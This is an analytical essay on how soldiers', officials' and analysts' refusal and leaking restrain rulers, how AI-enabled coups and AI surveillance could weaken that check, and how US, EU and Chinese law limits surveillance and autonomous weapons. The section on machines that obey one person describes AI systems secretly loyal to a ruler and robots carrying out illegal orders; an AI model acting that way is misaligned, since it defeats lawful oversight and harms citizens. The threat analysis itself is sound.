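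These figures probably overstate how much defections cause success. Soldiers desert governments that they expect to lose, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. A government that can't pay anyone may lose both its soldiers' loyalty and its hold on power. Defections are also easier to document after a regime falls, when officers have reason to say that they opposed it. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that the underlying data leaves out many campaigns and counts some as nonviolent even though they involved riots.

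Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to campaigns becoming smaller and governments learning how to resist them, so it isn't direct evidence that soldiers have become more obedient.

Sharon Erickson Nepstad's *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011) closely compares a few uprisings, including those in East Germany and China. She finds that troop loyalty was among the clearest differences between those that succeeded and those that failed. Like the statistics, her finding is evidence that refusal matters a lot, but it doesn't show how often a determined government could have got around it. Yoon failed in Seoul without any unit changing sides, so outright defection isn't always necessary.

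### Why coups depend on expectations

A coup depends on obedience within the army. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to argue that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains this as a situation where each person has an incentive to do what the others do. Officers don't want to fight their own army or be on the losing side. Singh rejects two common views of coups, that the stronger side wins as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins as in an election. Orbach relates that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

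A small calculation shows why beliefs might matter so little. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 1 to an officer, being on the losing side costs him *c*, and siding with the government he prefers is worth *b*. If *p* is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, he gains more by joining it when

*p* > ½ + *b* ÷ (2 × (1 + *c*)).

If he faced no penalty for losing and valued his conscience as much as winning (*c* = 0, *b* = 1), he would never join. If losing meant prison or death, say *c* = 9, he would join if he thought the coup had more than a 55% chance of succeeding. The calculation assumes that he has to pick a side, but real officers can often wait.

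Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, and if nobody contradicts them, the announcement can become true. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, uses Singh's theory in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* to explain how a minority can win. Most soldiers may support the government, but if each thinks the others have joined the plotters, none will resist.

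Orbach thinks that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight detailed cases in Singh's book come from Ghana, and its data leave out coups before 1950. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, but they lost once the emperor openly opposed them, because even their sympathisers regarded his word as divine. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory implies they should, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases weaken Singh's claim that convictions don't matter, but expectations about who will win could still be decisive where convictions are weaker.

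### Machines that obey one person

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves. Such a machine obeys its owner regardless of who is likely to win. Its owner doesn't have to persuade it, and it can't become afraid and give up halfway through a coup, as the Moscow plotters did when they stopped trusting their troops. If a few hundred armed machines surrounded a parliament at once, they would also give every human officer watching a reason to think the coup would succeed.

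Forethought thinks an army could come to obey one man against the law without anyone announcing it. In one of its scenarios, tension with a rival leads a country to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. AI systems could also be loyal to somebody without the institution knowing.

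The report applies the same reasoning to civil servants. Officials can interpret an order narrowly, refuse it or tell the press, and replacing them with loyal AI systems would remove that check. Forethought worries especially about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. If South Korea's election commission had been run by software that only the president controlled, Yoon would not have needed soldiers to access its servers.

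Such machines would not have to replace a whole army if, as Forethought argues, a few battalions can carry out a coup. It cites coups by even smaller forces: 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

These numbers include only the people who acted first. Ten soldiers can't defeat an army, so a coup on that scale works only if thousands of others join in or stand aside. In Gabon, French paratroopers restored the president within about two days, because they took orders from France and weren't influenced by who Gabonese soldiers thought was winning. All three countries had small armies and weak institutions, and a large democracy with several independent forces would be a much harder target. The examples support Singh's view of coups better than they support any particular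 estimate of how many machines a coup would need.

Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force could be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The 90% might do nothing by design, since an engineer who worries about robots taking sides might make them stand still whenever authorities disagree about the law. In South Korea, soldiers' passivity helped parliament because it needed only a few hours in which nobody dragged its members out. If most of an automated force stood still, however, that would help whoever already controlled the machines that were still active.

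### Technicians, cautious generals and half-automated armies

The technicians and suppliers who keep the machines working can refuse too. A programmer with the right access might have more power than any single soldier, since he could ground a whole fleet. But refusal by most technical workers would take effect too slowly to stop a coup. A charged drone can fly tonight even if the mechanics walk out this afternoon, and South Korea's martial law lasted only about six hours. Their refusal would matter much more to a ruler who had to keep the machines running for years, although he could recruit some technicians abroad.

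Armies also distrust systems they can't predict. Forethought agrees but argues that competition will overcome this distrust, because an army that waits may face a rival that didn't. The strongest version of its argument assumes millions of AI researchers that are smarter than people and improve weapons very rapidly, which is far beyond present technology. The war in Ukraine supports a milder version, since units there have tested AI targeting that their own pilots called unfinished. Generals' caution may also weaken the safeguard of refusal, because a commander who wants predictable weapons will prefer ones that always follow orders to ones that sometimes judge an order unlawful. Forethought notes that present military AI follows instructions and leaves legal questions to its human operators.

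For years to come, most armies will probably consist mainly of people, with machines doing some of the work. Forethought replies that a few automated battalions could be enough to seize power. This argument is weaker if the human majority expects such an attempt and has agreed in advance how to respond, because a minority relies on surprise and uncertainty to win. But partial automation can make soldiers less likely to refuse orders even if it doesn't replace most of them. In Seoul, soldiers met citizens face to face and could see what they were asked to do. An operator who watches a screen from a distance and sends a machine to block a door may find it easier to comply.

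A ruler could also reserve the machines for the tasks that people are most likely to refuse. He might leave human police to direct traffic and investigate burglaries, and use a small automated force to break up demonstrations or guard his palace. The automated share of his forces would then be a poor measure of how much people could still limit his power by refusing orders.

### Soldiers who obey

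People can't be relied on to refuse orders to commit atrocities. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged Germans. In July 1942, its commander ordered it to kill the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse older men who didn't feel able to take part. About a dozen stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting started, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day. Those who stepped forward were not shot or imprisoned, so fear of punishment explains little of the obedience.

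Browning's evidence counts heavily against any claim that most people would refuse unlawful orders. It also helps the case for machines, because fear of comrades' contempt or a wish for revenge would not influence a weapon designed to refuse such orders. That weapon could behave better than the men of Battalion 101 in every situation its designers had anticipated.

The ruler may, however, choose how the machines are designed. Soldiers differ from one another in ways that nobody fully controls, so even a carefully selected army may contain an officer who refuses orders, as Xu Qinxian did, or a colonel who halts his troops before a bridge. Copies of the same software will all make the same decision, so no soldier has to be brave if that decision is right, but no machine will break ranks if it is wrong. Machines built to follow the law could therefore replace human refusal as a check, but only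 as long as the people they are meant to restrain can't retrain them.

Even rare refusal can limit rulers, because they seldom know in advance which units will obey and can lose office or their lives if an order fails. The plotters of the 1991 Moscow coup cancelled their attack on the Russian parliament building without finding out what their troops would have done. Such doubt may have restrained rulers more often than open refusal has, and obedient machines would remove much of it.

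### Analysts who leak

People who handle secret information can limit a government without openly disobeying orders. In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the US Army's intelligence school, revealed the army's surveillance of civil rights and anti-war groups in a magazine article. More than a hundred former agents then told him what they had done. The Senate held hearings, and the army wound the programme down.

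Technicians have exposed surveillance too. In 2006, Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, revealed a room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the National Security Agency. Snowden's 2013 leak led Congress to end the agency's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015. That collection had begun in 2001, about twelve years before the public saw proof of it. Leaks are a slow check, and they work best where newspapers can print them and a legislature can act on them.

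Open refusal by analysts has achieved less. In 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, announced that they would no longer take part in surveillance of Palestinians, which they said the state used for political persecution. The military dismissed them from the reserves and continued the surveillance. The Stasi kept most of its informers' names secret until the regime fell, even though tens of thousands of officers and informers knew some of them.

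AI analysts might replace officials who could refuse to help with arrests or disclose the plans. In South Korea, the defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including party leaders and the speaker of parliament. That commander asked the deputy director of the National Intelligence Service for help. The deputy director did not help, and told lawmakers about the request three days later. The agency's director publicly denied that the president had ordered any arrests, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence of two and a half years for that false statement, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court finalizes 2 1/2-year prison term for ex-spy chief* (2026). With an AI system that had access to phone locations, the commander would not have needed a colleague in another agency, and lawmakers might not have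 learned of the list so soon.

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed conspiracies to estimate how likely people are to reveal a secret. His lowest figure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a programme known to 30,000 people would have about a 45% chance of leaking within five years, and one known to 300 people only about 0.6%. The rate comes from just three cases, and it must vary with how shocking the secret is and how the state treats leakers. It still suggests roughly how much less likely a leak becomes when software replaces most of the people who would have known the secret.

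Automation could also make each leak larger. A Stasi clerk who wanted to expose the ministry could have carried a few files out of the building. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, with access to far more than one analyst's cases, and he copied documents about dozens of programmes. An agency that replaced its analysts with AI would still need administrators, and any of them might be able to copy all the questions officials had asked the AI about people.

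## Legal limits on mass surveillance

Courts and legislatures can restrain a government even if its analysts would never refuse an order or leak a file. But most of their rules apply when an agency obtains information, such as the requirement that police get a judge's permission to search a house or tap a phone. Far fewer apply to what the agency later infers from records it already holds.

American police usually don't need a warrant to analyse data they already hold lawfully, which matters more now that AI can read files that used to go unread. For example, a police force that has lawfully kept two years of licence-plate scans could buy software that lists everyone who regularly drives to a particular mosque on Fridays. The force would then know the likely religion of thousands of people.

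### What counts as a search in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. Police who search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. To get one, they have to show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and describe exactly what they want to search. If courts don't regard a form of surveillance as a search, though, the Fourth Amendment requires neither a warrant nor a reason for it. Many surveillance cases are therefore about whether the police conducted a search.

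Until *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts deciding whether surveillance was a search looked mainly for a physical intrusion. In that case, FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the caller could reasonably expect privacy, and it has used that test ever since.

In the 1970s the Court added a large exception, the third-party doctrine. It ruled in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 that a telephone subscriber had none in the numbers he dialled. The Court reasoned that both had voluntarily given the information to a company and so had accepted the risk that the company would pass it on. Taken literally, this doctrine would now expose nearly everything people do on their phones, because a company usually has a copy.

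*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that accessing seven days of these records was a search. As Justice Elena Kagan summarised the Court's reasons in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), phone location records reveal far more than bank records do, and nobody can live normally without creating them. They also cover everyone, so the police can look up a person's past movements without having decided in advance to follow that person.

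The Court also reasoned in *Carpenter* that following a suspect for weeks used to be so difficult and costly that the police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every journey. It held that new technology did not remove that expectation. A lawyer could make a similar argument about AI analysts, since people could once expect that nobody would have time to read everything about them. No Supreme Court decision has yet extended the argument from collecting records to reading them.

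### Baltimore's planes and Google's location records

In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city every second during daylight. A person appeared as little more than a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a house, then use street cameras and plate readers to identify the person. Local activists sued, and a federal appeals court ruled on the case in 2021.

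The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, ruled by eight votes to seven that police access to data from Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme was a search, and that the programme was unconstitutional without warrants. The city had argued that people appeared only as anonymous dots and that the planes lost track of them at night. The majority replied that police could link the tracks from different days because most people start and end the day at home. It judged the programme by what police could deduce from combined records, and an AI system that analyses such records would have to be judged the same way. The ruling binds only courts in those five states, and Baltimore had stopped the flights months earlier.

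The Supreme Court returned to the subject of phone location data on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie*. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 phones that had been within 150 metres of the building during one hour. The officers chose nine of these to follow over two hours, and then three to identify, including one that belonged to Okello Chatrie.

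Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little, but Kagan answered that even a short period lets officers see who visited an abortion clinic or attended "a political rally". The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Kagan replied that people don't give up their privacy by using the ordinary features of a phone. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason, which was that the records were Chatrie's property even though Google stored them.

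The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. Chatrie's lawyers say that a geofence warrant makes Google search the data of hundreds of millions of users to find a few, like a warrant to open every safe-deposit box in a bank. According to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, the decision seems to leave intact another appeals court's view that such warrants are always unconstitutional. If the Supreme Court eventually agreed with that view, police would also lose other searches of whole databases, such as a request for everyone who looked up a certain poison.

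Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the officers had first asked for wider data and account details on all 19 phones. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In July 2025, almost a year before the Court ruled, Google began storing location histories on users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them.

Kagan also repeated an old rule that a search is "good or bad when it starts", whatever it turns up. The rule protects suspects, because the police can't justify an illegal search by what they found. But it also leads judges to focus on the moment when the police get the data. If the police got it legally, a judge has little occasion to ask what their software later inferred from it.

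### Buying the data

The police in *Chatrie* demanded the data, but the government can also legally buy people's personal data from brokers without a warrant, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. A 1986 law bars phone companies and online services from giving the government customer records without legal process, but it generally doesn't cover brokers who got similar information from an app. Federal agencies have also taken the view that buying data is not a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data sold on the open market.

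The Fourth Amendment restricts the government because of what governments can do with information, and the police, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. That is a reason to stop the police from buying lists of phone locations, though there is some logic in letting them see data that an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy. Don Bell of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Mother Jones that such a purchase is like paying a landlord to let the police into a flat instead of getting a warrant.

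Bell's comparison works if the data still belongs to the person it describes. Gorsuch's reasoning might not establish that for purchased data, because he relied on Google's terms, which described the history as the user's own information and let users delete it. A free weather app's terms may let the company sell whatever it collects. Kagan's reasoning fits purchases better, since people who check the weather are only using their phones in the ordinary way. Yet she wrote that the intrusion occurs when the police "demand" the information, which may not cover buying it. Just Security concludes that *Chatrie* does not settle whether agencies may buy such data, and that purchases may fall entirely outside the Fourth Amendment unless the law changes dramatically.

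Congress could ban government agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, without waiting for the courts. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for such a ban, but the Senate never voted on the bill. A newer bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act, would require probable cause before federal law enforcement accesses Americans' private digital data. It has been in a House committee since April 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. In 2025 Montana became the first state to ban its own police from buying such data, but its law doesn't bind federal agencies.

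### Searching messages under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect from American companies the messages and calls of foreigners outside the United States, without a warrant for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too. FBI staff can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a judge's approval.

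Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners, but it produces a database in which officials can look up Americans who were never targets. Supporters say these searches are how the FBI discovers that a foreign government is plotting against an American or recruiting one. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure supports the collection, but it doesn't show how much of the briefing depends on searches for Americans, for which reformers want to require a warrant.

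Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it until 2029 with more internal checks on the FBI, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill. Collection has continued under approvals that a special court grants for a year at a time. McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains that an approval stays valid even if the law lapses. The current approval runs until 17 March 2027.

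The renewal was still undecided in December 2026. Some senators wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but negotiators had not settled whether to do so as of 18 November. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that they were still working on the bill in early December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, supports a quick renewal and expects that a "very different" law would pass next year. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* describes a letter from more than two dozen groups who want Congress to wait, require a warrant and ban data purchases from brokers. The groups argue that AI makes it cheaper than ever to work out Americans' habits, associations and beliefs from such data.

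Section 702 is unusual in having rules on analysis as well as collection, but legislators wrote the rules on analysis for people typing search terms. The statute defines a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications, and the strictest rules apply when a term identifies an American. An official might ask an AI system what a foreign group is planning and who is helping it. The answer could name ten Americans even though the official typed none of their names. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models in this work weakens the rules that protect Americans. Congress could fix part of the problem by applying the rules to what the system returns as well as to what the official asks.

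### State and city rules on plate readers

American courts have mostly allowed the police to use license plate readers without a warrant, because anyone on the street can see a license plate. In 2020, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the police had not conducted a search by using four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. It warned that enough cameras in enough places would reveal so much that using them would become a search, but it didn't say how many that would take.

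States and cities have therefore written most of the limits on license plate readers, and these limits differ widely. New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping most scans is among the strictest. Since 2025, Virginia has allowed police to keep scans for 21 days and search them only for listed purposes, and has barred police from tracking people because of lawful speech. California has restricted sharing scans with federal and out-of-state agencies since 2016. Illinois bars police from sharing scans to help enforce immigration or abortion laws. Many other states have no law on plate readers, so each police department writes its own policy.

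Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 voters in several cities chose to remove Flock cameras or to require public approval for new ones. A city can control its own cameras this way, but not those of the next town, a shopping centre or a residents' association. Short retention periods protect people more reliably than limits on sharing because deleted scans can't be misused, but they don't help if an outside agency copies the data before it is deleted.

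### Everyone who went to three protests

*The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank-Harmon and Cavedon, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago. A plate reader recognises the slogan on her bumper sticker and sends an alert. If a federal agency went further and asked an AI analyst to list everyone who had attended three protests against its policies, the need for a warrant would depend mainly on where the agency got the data.

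| Source of the data | Does the agency need a warrant? | What else might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations that it orders a company to hand over | Yes, except in emergencies | A judge should refuse, because attending a protest isn't a crime |
| Phone locations that it buys from a broker | No, in the government's view | The Supreme Court has not ruled on this |
| Licence-plate scans near the protests | Usually not | State and city rules on searching and sharing |
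| Its own video of the marches, searched with face recognition | Usually not | Local bans, which don't bind federal agencies |
| Public posts about the protests | No | The agency's own guidelines |
| Private messages held by an American company | Generally yes | The same need for probable cause |
| Messages already collected under Section 702 | No | The search has to be for foreign intelligence, with few exceptions |

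If somebody set fire to a shop during the second march, the agency could probably get a warrant for phones near the shop at that time. It would struggle to justify a warrant for everyone at all three marches. The circle in *Chatrie* covered about 70,000 square metres and contained 19 phones. A circle of the same size around a packed city square could contain tens of thousands, nearly all belonging to people not suspected of a crime.

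The agency buys phone locations and searches plate scans. The AI analyst picks out the phones and cars that were nearby on all three days, finds where each spends the night, and looks up the names in vehicle and address records. None of this requires a warrant, because the agency already has the records. Some of the names will belong to journalists or to people who live on the square. A lawyer could cite the Baltimore ruling and argue that combining the records amounts to a search. The government would answer that three afternoons are far from the whole of a person's movements. The Supreme Court has rejected that kind of argument only for phone locations that the police demand.

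The Privacy Act of 1974 might help more. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people use their First Amendment rights, including assembly, unless another law or the person allows it or the record is pertinent to authorised law enforcement. In 2019 an appeals court relied on this to order the FBI to delete a memo about the editor of an anti-war website. But an agency that says it is investigating an assault at a march can claim the exception for a long list of marchers. The act also doesn't cover city or state police.

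The people on the list would have trouble suing, because they probably wouldn't know about it. Even if they did, *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about the US Army's surveillance of protesters, would stand in their way. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that people who merely felt deterred by the army's files had not suffered the kind of harm that lets someone sue. They would have a much better case if the agency used the list to refuse them jobs or search their homes. But a ruler who only wants people to stay at home could achieve that through the list's existence, without causing the kind of injury that *Laird* requires.

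### The European Union

European law regulates analysis much more directly. The EU's rules on police data apply to all "processing", which includes consulting and combining records that an agency already holds. Police may process data on political opinions, or use biometric data to identify someone, only when strictly necessary. An agency that wanted a list of protesters would therefore need a legal basis for the search itself, however it had obtained the data.

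Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the same idea to police software in February 2023. The state of Hesse used a Palantir system to connect police databases, and Hamburg had passed a law that would have allowed something similar. The court held that automated analysis of stored data is a separate intrusion on rights because it can produce new knowledge about people, including those who had only been witnesses or victims. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. The court required clear limits on which data the police may combine and how serious the suspected crime has to be, but it did not ban the software.

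The EU's AI Act adds a ban on one kind of surveillance. Since February 2025, police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list as they walk past. The Act has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
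- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they may start first and request it within 24 hours. None of the exceptions covers attendance at a peaceful protest.

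The EU AI Act's ban on police use of face recognition in public applies only to real-time use. Police who search a recording of a march the next day will come under looser rules, which require a link to a crime and usually approval within 48 hours. In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital-rights groups argued that this broke the Act, partly because the police could get results quickly enough to count as real time. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part. The size of the crowd may have influenced that decision more than the Act, which nobody had yet enforced against Hungary.

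The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. A domestic intelligence service could therefore run the live face searches that the Act forbids police to run, though other laws would still apply to it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of messages had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. But the court accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk with adequate safeguards.

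### China

Despite its extensive surveillance, China has a privacy law that applies to government bodies as well as companies. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras and face recognition in public places only when public security requires them, and it requires clear signs. Regulations that took effect in April 2025 ban public-security cameras in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. They also require operators to keep footage for at least 30 days, whereas American and European retention rules usually set a maximum.

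China's privacy laws restrain companies more than the state. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the face and fingerprint data of a law lecturer who had sued it. No one is publicly known to have won a comparable case against the police over political surveillance. Police can authorise monitoring of a suspect's communications themselves, without a judge's approval. Courts answer to the Communist Party, and the term "public security" is broad enough to cover most of what the police want to do.

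The Chinese government sometimes punishes officials who misuse data. In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Officials turned the COVID-19 health codes on their phones red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. After an outcry on social media, the authorities admitted that this had been done to 1,317 depositors and disciplined five officials. Public anger can therefore work as a check even in China. But the Communist Party decided which misuse to punish, and the police in Xinjiang have never faced such an inquiry. If a Chinese agency asked for a list of everyone who had attended three protests, no outside body could make it explain why.

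### How limits are enforced

American courts can usually hear a challenge to surveillance only if the person suing can show that the government watched them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later, Edward Snowden leaked a secret order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records. The ACLU was one of those customers, so it could sue.

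The end of the US government's bulk collection of phone records is one of the clearest successes for legal limits on mass surveillance, but it came only after Edward Snowden's leak. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that the law didn't authorise the programme. An appeals court agreed in May 2015, and Congress ended the programme the following month. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it with too few to start new investigations.

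Tighter rules appeared to reduce the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data, though searches rose again in 2025. In 2022, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested around the racial-justice protests of 2020, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its procedures, and Congress wrote stricter approval rules into law in 2024. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose by about a third, to 7,413, in 2025, which the official statistical report describes as a slight increase.

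Those figures count only the searches that staff logged. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes a ruling in which the special court criticised filtering tools at the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency. Staff could filter the results of a broad search down to particular people, including Americans, without recording this as a search for an American, so auditors had no record of these searches to check. The article argues against renewing the law. It relies on press reports of the ruling, which is unpublished, so the number of people affected is unknown.

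The FBI's director told Congress that more than 99% of the bureau's queries follow the rules. For 7,413 searches, that would mean at most about 74 violations, but neither number would include unlogged searches. An AI analyst could make this problem worse, because an official can narrow down an answer through a series of follow-up questions. It could also make auditing easier if the agency had to store every question and answer and let the court's staff read them.

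Local enforcement has been slow too. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing license plate data with police in other states, almost ten years after the state's restrictions took effect. Illinois officials found the same year that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to data from the state's cameras. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that congressional Democrats plan to investigate federal agencies' AI surveillance tools once they take over in January. They will be able to demand documents and question officials under oath, but changing the law will require the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

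## Legal limits on autonomous weapons

The rules on using an armed drone depend on whether a government is fighting a war or policing its own people. The law of war covers armies that fight each other or organised rebels. Human rights law limits the force that police and other officials may use outside a war, and domestic law decides whether a government may use its army at home. Most debate about autonomous weapons concerns war, but a ruler who wanted to coerce his own population would mainly face the rules on policing and on using the army at home.

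### War and policing

In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters at any time, unless those fighters have surrendered or can no longer fight. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that soldiers must also distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns that such weapons make the rules harder to follow because users have difficulty predicting and limiting the weapons' effects.

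Riots and scattered violence don't count as armed conflict, so the law of war doesn't cover a government that sends drones against a protest. Police may use much less force than soldiers. Under principles that a UN congress adopted in 1990, they may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and they should normally give a warning first. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Governments usually take the committee's interpretations seriously but don't have to follow them. China never ratified the treaty, and the United States ratified it on the condition that people can't rely on it directly in American courts.

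American courts judge police shootings under the Fourth Amendment. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe that he poses a serious threat to them or to others. A machine that selects its own targets would probably have difficulty meeting this standard. Software can learn the shape of a tank, but a deadly threat has no particular shape, and a man holding a phone can look much like a man holding a pistol. Police officers often justify a shooting by saying that they feared for their lives, but that justification does not apply when only a drone is at risk.

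The rules on policing are sometimes looser than the rules on warfare. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on rioters. An army could not legally use tear gas on enemy soldiers the way the police in Haryana used it on farmers.

A government may also claim to be at war so that it can use the looser rules on killing that apply in wartime. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats that they say were carrying drugs, and the Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. By the end of that year, the attacks had killed more than 100 people. The Coast Guard would once have tried to arrest them. Many legal scholars reject the administration's claim because smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. A government could try to use the same argument against a domestic movement.

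### Using the army at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the US armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. In practice, soldiers may not search homes or arrest people, but they can lend equipment to the police and share information. The act doesn't cover civilian agencies such as ICE, or the National Guard when a state governor commands it.

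The Posse Comitatus Act would still apply if the military replaced soldiers with machines. It covers anyone who uses part of the armed forces to enforce the law, so a general who sent army drones to round up migrants would violate it just as one who sent infantry would. But the act doesn't cover civilian agencies, so it didn't apply when Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. It also wouldn't apply if ICE or a city police force bought armed robots.

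Prosecutors have almost never charged anyone under the Posse Comitatus Act, and the Justice Department, which would have to bring a case, answers to the president. The act has mattered more as a rule that officers and military lawyers follow and can cite when they object to an order. A force of machines would have fewer people who could object. Courts can also apply the act in civil cases. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had violated it by using Marines and National Guard troops for roadblocks and crowd control in Los Angeles, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

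The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress began passing in 1792. They let a president send the armed forces into a state that asks for help. He can also send them against the state's wishes if he considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order those involved to go home, but he doesn't need a vote in Congress, and the laws set no time limit. The Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists, though later cases suggest that judges might step in if he acted in bad faith.

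The Insurrection Act does not restrict which weapons a president may use. One section lets the president use the militia, the armed forces or "any other means" to suppress a conspiracy, and those means could easily include autonomous weapons. The constitutional limits on police shootings would still apply to soldiers and robots, but a court would probably consider a violation only after somebody had died.

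Presidents who used the Insurrection Act have needed troops. In 1992, George H. W. Bush sent about 3,500 soldiers and Marines to Los Angeles to help end several days of rioting. On a call to a house in Compton, a police officer asked the Marines with him to cover him, meaning that they should be ready to shoot. Marines understand the phrase as a request to open fire, so they fired more than 200 rounds into the house, though nobody was hit. Machines trained and tested for war could make similar mistakes in a city, and a whole fleet could make the same mistake.

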